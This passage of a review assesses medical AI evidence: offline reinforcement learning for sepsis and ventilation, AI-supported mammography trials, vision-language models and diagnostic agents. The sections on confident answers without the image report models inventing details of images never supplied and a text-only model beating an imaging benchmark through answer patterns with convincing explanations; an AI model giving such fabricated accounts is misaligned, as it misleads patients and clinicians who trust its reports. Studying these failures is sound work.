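Records of dying patients can also mislead a program. When doctors and a family agree that further treatment is futile, the doctors stop the vasopressors and keep the patient comfortable. A program that learns from these records may associate the worst test results with withdrawing treatment. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, call this copying of harmful patterns "toxic mimicry". The AI Clinician's team had tried to prevent it by excluding patients who died soon after their vasopressors stopped, but such rules can't reliably show why doctors stopped the drugs.

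Ren and Liao tested for the problem by raising only the lactate measurement in a patient's record and observing how the recommendation changed. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and a high level usually means the patient needs more support. One of their two models instead recommended a lower vasopressor dose. The other, built with safeguards against this kind of error, responded sensibly. Fitted Q-evaluation and measures of how well a model imitates doctors can't detect this fault. The test uses current guidelines as its standard, so it can find dangerous advice but can't show that a policy would improve on them.

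### Rewards that come too late

A sepsis record can contain up to 20 treatment decisions but only one outcome, survival or death. The outcome gives little indication of which decision mattered, so it is hard to train or evaluate a policy. One remedy is to reward smaller successes along the way. In *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment*, Kumar, Saran and colleagues (2026) gave their program 0.3 points at each step for adequate blood pressure, 0.3 for adequate oxygen and 0.2 for low lactate, with a penalty of 1 if the patient would die within 48 hours.

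Frequent rewards make learning easier, but they can also mislead. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warned in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that a program rewarded only for reaching blood-pressure targets could cause long-term harm by giving too much vasopressor. The survival reward avoids that danger, but it gives the program very sparse feedback.

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) derived rewards from the summaries that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. A language model used each summary to score the patient's course from 1 (death after rapid and possibly preventable deterioration) to 5 (a good recovery). A second model learned to assign rewards to individual treatment steps so that patients with better scores received higher totals. On records from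 about 25,000 intensive-care stays, a treatment policy trained on these rewards appeared to increase days without organ support and shorten shock, with about the same mortality as policies trained on outcomes alone.

Unlike the AI Clinician's reward, this reward distinguishes a full recovery from mere survival. But doctors write the summaries about their own care, after they know how the patient fared. A smooth recovery may also reflect a milder illness, so the confounding that Rhee found in disability scores could affect these scores too.

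### Treatments missing from the records

A program that learns only from past cases has no evidence about treatments that doctors never tried. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The program had almost no examples of very sick patients left untreated, so nothing in the data corrected its overestimate of how well they would do without treatment.

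Most recent offline RL methods therefore try to keep the policy close to the data. A popular one, conservative Q-learning, lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the records. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that this isn't enough, because a series of actions that are each common in the records can still bring a patient into a condition that the records don't cover well.

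Their method first learns a boundary, called the guardian, around the combinations of patient state and treatment that are common in the records. It then learns a model of how patients respond and searches for the policy with the highest reward, while limiting how often the policy may cross the guardian's boundary and how often it may breach safety limits on the patient's condition. The researchers prove that, given enough data and certain assumptions, a policy that meets these limits will very probably keep to combinations that are common in the records.

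Yan and colleagues report a 78% reduction in "mortality estimates" compared with the doctors' decisions in Boston sepsis records. The figure is a model's prediction from old records, and no patient received the treatment. If 20% of patients die now, a 78% fall would leave 4.4%, and it is hard to believe that better doses of two familiar treatments could achieve that. The guardian reduces the danger of untried actions, but its guarantee doesn't cover confounding. A policy can recommend only treatments that are common in the records and still rely on a wrong explanation of why some patients who received them survived.

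Simulated patients provide a different check, because researchers can try any treatment on them. In *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained programs to adjust ventilators, which breathe for patients whose lungs are failing. They evaluated the programs on past records and then on 98 "digital twins", computer models of the heart and lungs based on data from patients at a German hospital. The safety limits required enough oxygen in the blood, not too much carbon dioxide, and an air pressure low enough to avoid injuring the lungs.

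| Policy | Estimated value on records | Safety limits met in digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| BCQ, an older RL method | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| DeepVent, an older RL method | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| T-CQL, the new method | 0.87 | 48.0% |

Both older methods scored much better than the doctors on records but worse in the simulation. Of the two, DeepVent scored higher on records but lower in the simulation, so the ranking based on records was also wrong. The new method came first on both measures, but its lead over the doctors in the simulation was only about four of the 98 digital twins. It also broke at least one of the limits more than half the time. Digital twins can be wrong about real lungs, so this experiment is better evidence against relying on records than for any particular ventilator program.

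### Smaller questions

If records support only policies that resemble what doctors already do, RL should be most useful for small changes to existing practice, as Gottesman and colleagues argued in their guidelines. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025) took roughly this approach. The patients had septic shock, a form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, and were already receiving the usual vasopressor, norepinephrine. The program was used only to determine when to add a second one, vasopressin.

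Researchers used reinforcement learning to develop a rule for starting vasopressin, training it on 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and checking it on 10,217 patients from 227 US hospitals. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started the drug somewhat earlier, when patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. After statistical adjustment, patients whose treatment resembled the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital.

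This is stronger evidence than the AI Clinician had. Starting a drug is one decision rather than a long series of doses, so more patients match the rule, and doctors can read and question it. Even so, a rise from 31% to 87% would be a large change in practice. Doctors who start vasopressin early may also differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as how closely they watch their patients, and adjustment can remove only recorded differences. The study gives a good reason to run a randomised trial of earlier vasopressin, which would be informative even if no one ever used the program.

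### Tests with doctors and patients

There is little evidence from prospective tests, which are planned in advance instead of run on old records. A 2024 review cited by Yu and colleagues found that all the RL systems for critically ill patients still relied on retrospective evaluation. In sepsis, the closest thing to a randomised test of RL advice involved doctors but no patients. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 critical care physicians to decide how to treat six written cases, with the AI's information presented in three different ways.

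The AI had no significant effect on the quality of the doctors' decisions, but it moved them towards its advice. Doctors were better at correcting poor advice when the program presented it directly and with fewer options. The experiment used written cases, which leave out the time pressure and changing patients of a real ward, so it can't show what would happen there. It suggests that advice can influence doctors without helping them. If so, the quality of the policy matters a great deal even when a doctor makes the final decision.

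RL for insulin dosing has progressed further and has been tested on real patients. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested an RL system on 16 people in hospital with type 2 diabetes. Their average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and none of them had a severe episode of low blood sugar. But the trial had no comparison group, and regular meals and close attention from staff often improve blood glucose in hospital anyway. The trial therefore shows that such a system can operate on a ward for a short period without obvious harm, but not that it controls glucose better than doctors do. Sixteen patients are also too few to reliably reveal an uncommon danger. If a system caused severe low blood sugar in one patient in 20, there would be a 44% chance that none of the 16 had an episode.

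Dosing insulin is an easier problem for RL than treating sepsis. A blood test shows the effect of a dose within hours, so the program receives frequent rewards closely related to the treatment. Staff can also notice a falling glucose level and give sugar before the patient suffers lasting harm. Success with insulin is therefore weak evidence that RL can manage sepsis, where the reward is survival weeks later.

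### How large a trial would have to be

The largest claimed benefits would be the easiest to confirm. If 20% of sepsis patients die under usual care and a new policy cut that share by 78%, a randomised trial with about 130 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A more believable fall, from 20% to 18%, would require about 12,000 patients. A trial of 130 patients would be small for intensive care, yet no team appears to have published a randomised trial of a complete sepsis-dosing policy. Connecting a program to live hospital data and getting it approved are real obstacles, but researchers who believed the largest estimates would have a strong reason to overcome them.

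The same arithmetic makes a harmful policy hard to notice. In a unit that treats 200 sepsis patients a year, a policy that raised the death rate from 20% to 22% would cause about four extra deaths, which is less than the normal year-to-year variation. Individual cases wouldn't reveal the harm either, because the doses would look ordinary and the deaths would look like deaths from sepsis. A doctor can turn down a vasopressor within minutes if the patient's blood pressure rises too far, but can't easily reverse the organ damage from days of slightly too much fluid. If hospitals adopted RL dosing based only on results from records, they could use a harmful policy for years without finding out.

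## Do vision models make reading medical images safer?

Image reading is easier to test than sepsis treatment, because a biopsy or a later diagnosis usually shows whether a reading was right. This has let researchers run large trials, and the results in breast screening are good. Those trials tested programs that do one job. The evidence is much more mixed for general models, which answer questions about any scan.

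### From a scan to a decision

Many medical image classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which slide small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. Each filter multiplies the brightness values beneath it by its own numbers and adds up the results, so it gives a high value wherever the image contains a certain pattern, such as an edge. The next layer of filters works on those values and can pick out combinations of edges, such as the spiky outline of some tumours. After many layers, the network reduces the results to one score for the scan.

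Someone then has to choose a threshold above which a scan counts as suspicious. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more disease. Suppose 10,000 people attend screening and 60 of them have cancer. With invented figures, the choice might look like this:

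| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 95% | 88% | 57 | 3 | 1,193 |
| Middle threshold | 90% | 95% | 54 | 6 | 497 |
| High threshold | 80% | 98% | 48 | 12 | 199 |
| Middle threshold, new site | 90% | 90% | 54 | 6 | 994 |

At the middle threshold, the classifier correctly clears 95% of the healthy people, but there are 9,940 of them, so false alarms still outnumber cancers by about nine to one. The last row shows the same program and threshold at a hospital with different equipment. Specificity falls by only five percentage points, but false alarms double. Each false alarm means more tests and some weeks of worry for a healthy person.

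The new hospital would probably notice the extra false alarms, since its staff have to investigate them. A fall in sensitivity is harder to notice because nobody calls back the people the program cleared. A missed cancer is found only when it causes symptoms or a later scan shows it.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that a vision model can improve screening comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it to give each score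 to about a tenth of mammograms. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

Transpara also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Radiologists were told to read the image themselves before turning the marks on. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest risk, they were to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

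The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published that result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (*The Lancet*, January 2026).

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
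| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial also aimed to show that the interval-cancer rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than with standard screening. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met that goal, but it didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

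The interval rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, a difference of 11, while AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers. Many of the other 65 or so would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them earlier may help. But some might never have caused symptoms, and treating those would do only harm. Detecting such cancers, known as overdiagnosis, also inflates the sensitivity figure, because every detected cancer counts as a success.

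The types of cancer found are mostly reassuring. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the type most associated with overdiagnosis, and the AI group had 16 cases of aggressive triple-negative cancer against 6 in the standard group. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. The trial can't show how much overdiagnosis there was because, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

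The low rate of false alarms was due in large part to the radiologists. Transpara put 655 women in its highest-risk group, and radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them, although they were told to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Recalling the whole group would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 that took place. MASAI tested radiologists working with a program, so its results don't show how the program would perform alone.

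The 44% reduction in readings also saves less labour than it might suggest. A screening reading takes 30 to 60 seconds, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, so the 48,444 readings avoided in MASAI would take between 400 and 800 hours. The study found that halving the readings would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because they spend much of their time on other tasks.

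Vision models have produced similar gains in other detection tasks. Sánchez reviews a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients in which software that points out suspicious growths during the procedure raised the share of patients found to have a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. However, there is some evidence that endoscopists lose skill after relying on such software.

### Letting the program clear scans by itself

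A Spanish trial went further than MASAI by letting the program clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports results for 31,301 women. The trial compared two procedures on each woman's scan. In one, two radiologists read it independently without AI. In the other, the program declared low-risk scans normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every scan went through both procedures in parallel, so nobody had to depend on the program alone.

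The partly autonomous procedure cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. It also raised the recall rate by 14.8%, and so failed the trial's test for an acceptable recall rate. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. In a group of this size, these differences mean roughly 220 more recalls and 31 more cancers found, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer. Many women might accept that, but the result is less favourable than Sweden's, which came from the same version of Transpara.

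Letting a program clear scans alone also removes a chance to catch its mistakes. A radiologist who reads every scan can still find a cancer that the program scored low, but without that reading the threshold is the only safeguard. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations. Using AI to decide which scans needed a radiologist's further attention could have cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The study used old scans, so it couldn't show whether radiologists would read differently if they saw only the suspicious ones.

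Outside breast screening, the clearest evidence for autonomous reading is in diabetic eye disease. In a prospective trial of 900 people that Sánchez describes, a program working without a specialist had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, so it would miss about one case in eight. That may still be an improvement where patients would otherwise get no eye examination, provided they return for regular checks.

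### Shortcuts and unfamiliar images

A classifier can do well in testing for the wrong reasons. Suppose a hospital uses portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, and many of those patients have pneumonia. A network trained on the hospital's images can learn to recognise the portable machine instead of the disease. This is called shortcut learning. Testing on images from the same hospital won't reveal it, because the shortcut works there too. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, list shortcuts that earlier studies found in medical classifiers, including scanner artefacts, features correlated with race, and traces of a hospital's imaging methods that correlate with how common the disease is there.

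A model can score well on a test of reading medical images without seeing the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on the questions in ReXVQA, a large public test about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same test, it beat every leading image-reading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It could do this only by learning patterns in the questions and answer options. The model also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the correct ones, so reading them wouldn't have exposed the problem.

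A model that has learned the right features can still do worse when the images change. The Spanish trial used both ordinary mammography, which produces flat images, and tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin layers. With ordinary mammography, the AI procedure found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard reading did, and recalled an additional 1.3% of the women. With tomosynthesis, both rates were about the same as under standard reading. Radiologists also read the two types of image differently, so the program may not explain the whole difference. Either way, a hospital that changed its scanners could not assume that its old results would hold.

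Accuracy varies widely between settings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that pools published studies, measures accuracy by the probability that a scan with cancer scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.89, but the review estimated that accuracy in a new screening programme would probably be between 0.73 and 0.96. Neither the year nor the design of the studies explained the spread. An AI program at the lower end would be much less useful, and a hospital can find out where a program falls in that range only by testing it on its own patients.

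Software updates can have a similar effect even if the patients and scanners stay the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a mammography program. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the share was almost unchanged, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. MASAI used version 1.7, so a hospital that installs version 2.1 and keeps MASAI's rule for second readings is using a somewhat different test from the one in the trial.

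Average accuracy can also hide differences between groups of patients. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) cites research from 2021 showing that chest X-ray classifiers can miss findings more often in some groups than in others. In the invented example above, the classifier found 54 of 60 cancers. If it found 6 of 10 cancers in a minority group and 48 of 50 in everyone else, its sensitivity would be 60% for the minority group and 96% for the rest, but the hospital would see only the overall 90%.

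MASAI can't rule out such a difference because the trial didn't record race or ethnicity. Sensitivity was higher with AI across age groups and levels of breast density. Hernström and colleagues note that up to 35% of the population the trial served has an immigrant background, so the women were probably fairly diverse. A much larger English trial, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, may provide some of the missing evidence. It started in November, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

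### General models that describe scans

A single vision-language model can handle a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a photograph of a rash, and these models have improved quickly. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested them on difficult cases chosen to separate experts from novices. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. A later update, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported 57% for Google's newer model. The cases were unusually hard, so these scores understate how well the models would do on routine scans.

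Newer models now match or beat specialised programs on some medical tasks and are far behind on others. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested GPT-6 Astra and five rivals in September. GPT-6 Astra had the best medical scores of the six:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about medical images | 86.0 | 81.5 |
| Locating a structure in a flat image | 61.5 | 81.8 |
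| Locating a structure in a 3D scan | 73.9 | 59.4 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 57.1 |

Human experts scored 82.0 on the microscopy and pathology tasks. Rasheed and colleagues found that models could often locate the right structure, such as a cell nucleus, but struggled to identify its type. A user who sees a model outline a nucleus accurately might reasonably but wrongly trust it to identify the type too.

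Agents built on these models have a similar weakness. *ABRA* (2026) gave agents the controls of a radiology viewer and asked them to mark findings on scans. Several leading models completed nearly all the marking tasks correctly when the test supplied the findings. But when they had to find the abnormalities themselves, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.02 out of 1, GPT-5.4 scored 0.03 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.25. Newer models have since replaced these, but the result shows that an agent can operate hospital software competently and still enter a finding that has no basis in the scan.

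### Confident answers without the image

General models can also describe images they haven't been given. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about an image without attaching one. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions that are common in AI tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. When they repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from missing medical images, its answers leaned towards disease, with heart attacks and melanoma among the most common.

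A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a frightening diagnosis based on no image at all. This failure is easy to prevent, because ordinary software can check that an image has arrived before the model answers. Some models can also detect an unsuitable image. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced chest X-rays with a photograph of a cat, Gemma-4-26B usually replied, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest."

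It is harder to detect a model that receives the right scan and makes little use of it. Lotfinia and colleagues tested for this by keeping the question the same and changing the X-ray. If a model correctly says that one patient has fluid around the lungs, its answer should change when it sees an X-ray from a patient who doesn't. They tested eight systems whose developers had published the weights, including two text-only models for comparison:

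- **LLaVA-Med-7B**, a medical model, answered yes to every question whatever the image showed.
- **Mistral-Small-4-119B** changed its answers about as often when the new X-ray had the same finding as when it didn't.
- **Three other vision-language models and a plain image classifier** did use the image, but they changed only about half of their correct answers when the correct answer changed.

Some of the unchanged answers in the last group were probably ordinary misreadings of the second X-ray, so the test doesn't show that these models ignored the image half the time. But the classifier, which has no language ability, did best at judging whether a finding was present, so being able to discuss an X-ray didn't make a system more accurate at reading it. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

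Ordinary accuracy scores hid much of this. One text-only model scored 91.8% on a group of X-ray questions in which every finding was present, because it nearly always answered yes. The systems' stated confidence didn't help either, since it was no higher when a correct answer depended on the part of the image radiologists had marked as important.

The models in that audit are weaker than the leading commercial ones. In November, *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied related tests to Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The results for a single model differed considerably between brain scans and chest X-rays, so if a model uses the image well in one type of scan, that is weak evidence that it will in another. This is a particular problem for a product that accepts any image a user uploads.

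### Why the trial results don't carry over to general models

MASAI measured the combined effect of one version of one program, one manufacturer's mammography machines, a fixed threshold and at least one radiologist for every scan. Almost none of this applies to a general model. It usually gives a sentence instead of a calibrated score, so there may be no threshold for a hospital to adjust. Its answer can change with the wording of the question, and it will interpret scans that nobody tested it on. In MASAI, Transpara gave no score for 368 mammograms, so those women received standard screening. A general model that makes up a description when an image is missing wouldn't trigger this fallback.

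The Spanish and Swedish trials used the same version of the same program but obtained different recall results, so the way a clinic uses a program matters as well as its accuracy on test questions. A good result for a specialised program therefore may not apply to a general model, even though general models now outperform specialised programs on some tests. Most people who ask a chatbot about a scan have no radiologist reading the image alongside it and no screening programme to call them back.

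Trials could produce the same kind of evidence for a general model, one task at a time, but models are replaced faster than trials finish. MASAI enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and published its main result almost five years later. The Google model used in radiology tests changed from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon in the 14 months from September 2025 to November 2026. Hospitals can run a new version on stored scans with known outcomes, which would catch a large drop in accuracy within days. But this can't show how radiologists will respond to the new version's mistakes, and in MASAI, radiologists rejected most of the program's most urgent warnings.

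## What happens when doctors and patients rely on language models?

In several recent tests, language models diagnosed written cases more accurately than doctors did. How much this helps patients depends on who uses the model's answer. A doctor can ask a model for a second opinion, a patient can ask for advice without seeing a doctor, or an agent can question the patient and choose medical tests itself. Agents have produced some of the best scores, mostly in simulations. The benefits were much smaller, and sometimes absent, in studies where doctors and members of the public used the models.

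### An agent in a simulated clinic

Microsoft's agent, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), starts with a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. A study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 compared it with generalist physicians on two sets of cases. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) gives the share that each diagnosed correctly:

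| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 patients admitted to hospital from an emergency department | 80.3% | 46.8% |

Physicians without reference materials scored 22% on the hard cases, so looking things up made a large difference, but most of the gap remained.

No patients took part in the simulation. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of it. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and releases a finding only when the agent or physician asks for it. If they order a test that the real patient never had, the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case, because "not available" would hint that they were on the wrong track. Another model then scores the diagnosis from 1 to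 5 against the published one, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct. Physicians checked 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and found eight that might be a problem. Physicians' own scores for the diagnoses mostly agreed with the model's.

MAI-DxO is one language model playing five roles. One role keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one picks tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one flags poor-value tests, and one checks the others' work for consistency. These roles explain little of the score, because GPT-5 with a short prompt and no such roles got 78.9% of the hard cases right, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The roles added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost by about $3,000 a case, but made no significant difference in the emergency cases. Anyone with access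 to a leading general model therefore already has most of MAI-DxO's diagnostic ability.

The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage because they worked alone, and UA.News notes that specialists or teams would usually handle cases this difficult. Their 36% therefore understates what a patient with such an illness could expect from a good hospital. Some of the answers may also have been in a model's training data, since the journal published the cases between 2017 and 2025. But MAI-DxO did almost as well on the emergency cases, which come from a hospital database with restricted access, so memorization probably doesn't explain most of the result.

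The emergency cases are closer to everyday medicine, but they are still a selected group. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), all of these patients were ill enough to be admitted and had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Neither set of cases can therefore show what the agent would do with someone whose symptoms would clear up without treatment, and for whom it is best to order very little. The official answers are also uncertain. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected the diagnosis in 13. If the unreviewed records have the same error rate, nearly one in five of their official answers needs correcting.

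### Second opinions for doctors

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave o1, an older OpenAI model, diagnostic tasks that included past emergency cases from real patients' records. In one case described in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the model correctly suspected that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, explained the symptoms. The model outperformed physicians across the tasks, but epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) advises doctors to use such models only as an additional opinion until prospective studies confirm the benefit.

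Doctors may gain little from a language model even when it performs well on its own. Sánchez's review describes a trial in which 50 US doctors worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors who had the model and 74% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have asked poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial found a modest improvement when doctors received the facts of a case in stages, as they do in practice.

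Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tried to solve this problem by having the model review every visit automatically. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice. The tool, AI Consult, ran on GPT-4o and checked the notes as the clinician typed them, though the clinician still made every decision. It showed a green mark if it found no concerns, a yellow mark if it had advice the clinician could choose to open, and a red warning that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

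Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians then looked for errors in the notes from a selection of visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers estimated that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits and one treatment error in every 13.9. Together, these figures imply the following approximate error rates:

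| Type of error | Visits without AI Consult | Visits with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 55% | 48% |

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reviewing physicians saw only the notes, so care could have looked better than it was if the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes. The team included staff from Penda and OpenAI, who had an interest in a good result.

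A later randomised trial in the same clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The two groups saw different numbers of patients at each clinic, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show that the tool helped.

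Experts were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's records. But the trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure, and clinicians with the tool identified slightly fewer people at risk of diabetes. That last result may be due to chance, since the researchers compared many outcomes.

In the earlier study, reviewers found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only about 2% of the patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most such errors therefore can't have led to a treatment failure within two weeks. Many common illnesses get better even with imperfect treatment, which leaves little room for a better tool to improve recovery. The trial was also too small to detect a modest improvement. A trial that randomised patients would need about 22,000 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting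 a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, and one that randomised clinicians would need more.

Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and ignored 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in 28.4% of cases. Unused good advice was a more common problem here than the often-feared automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output when they should question it.

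AI Consult costs about four US cents per patient, so even a small benefit could justify it. But the best alternative to a language model may be simpler software rather than an unaided clinician. In 2019 and 2020 Penda introduced fixed-rule reminders for some common conditions, which covered far fewer situations than a language model can. Within a year, clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, though other quality improvements were also under way.

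### Patients who ask for themselves

A patient who consults a chatbot has to decide which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to believe. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

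When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response and significantly worse at identifying conditions.

Bean and colleagues used the transcripts to find out where this knowledge was lost:

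| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right response when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The first loss occurred because the models didn't get the facts they needed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. A doctor would normally ask about the missing details, but these models often answered without asking.

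Another loss, of about the same size, came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, so people were barely better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. This is understandable, because someone who could reliably recognize the right diagnosis would have little need for the chatbot.

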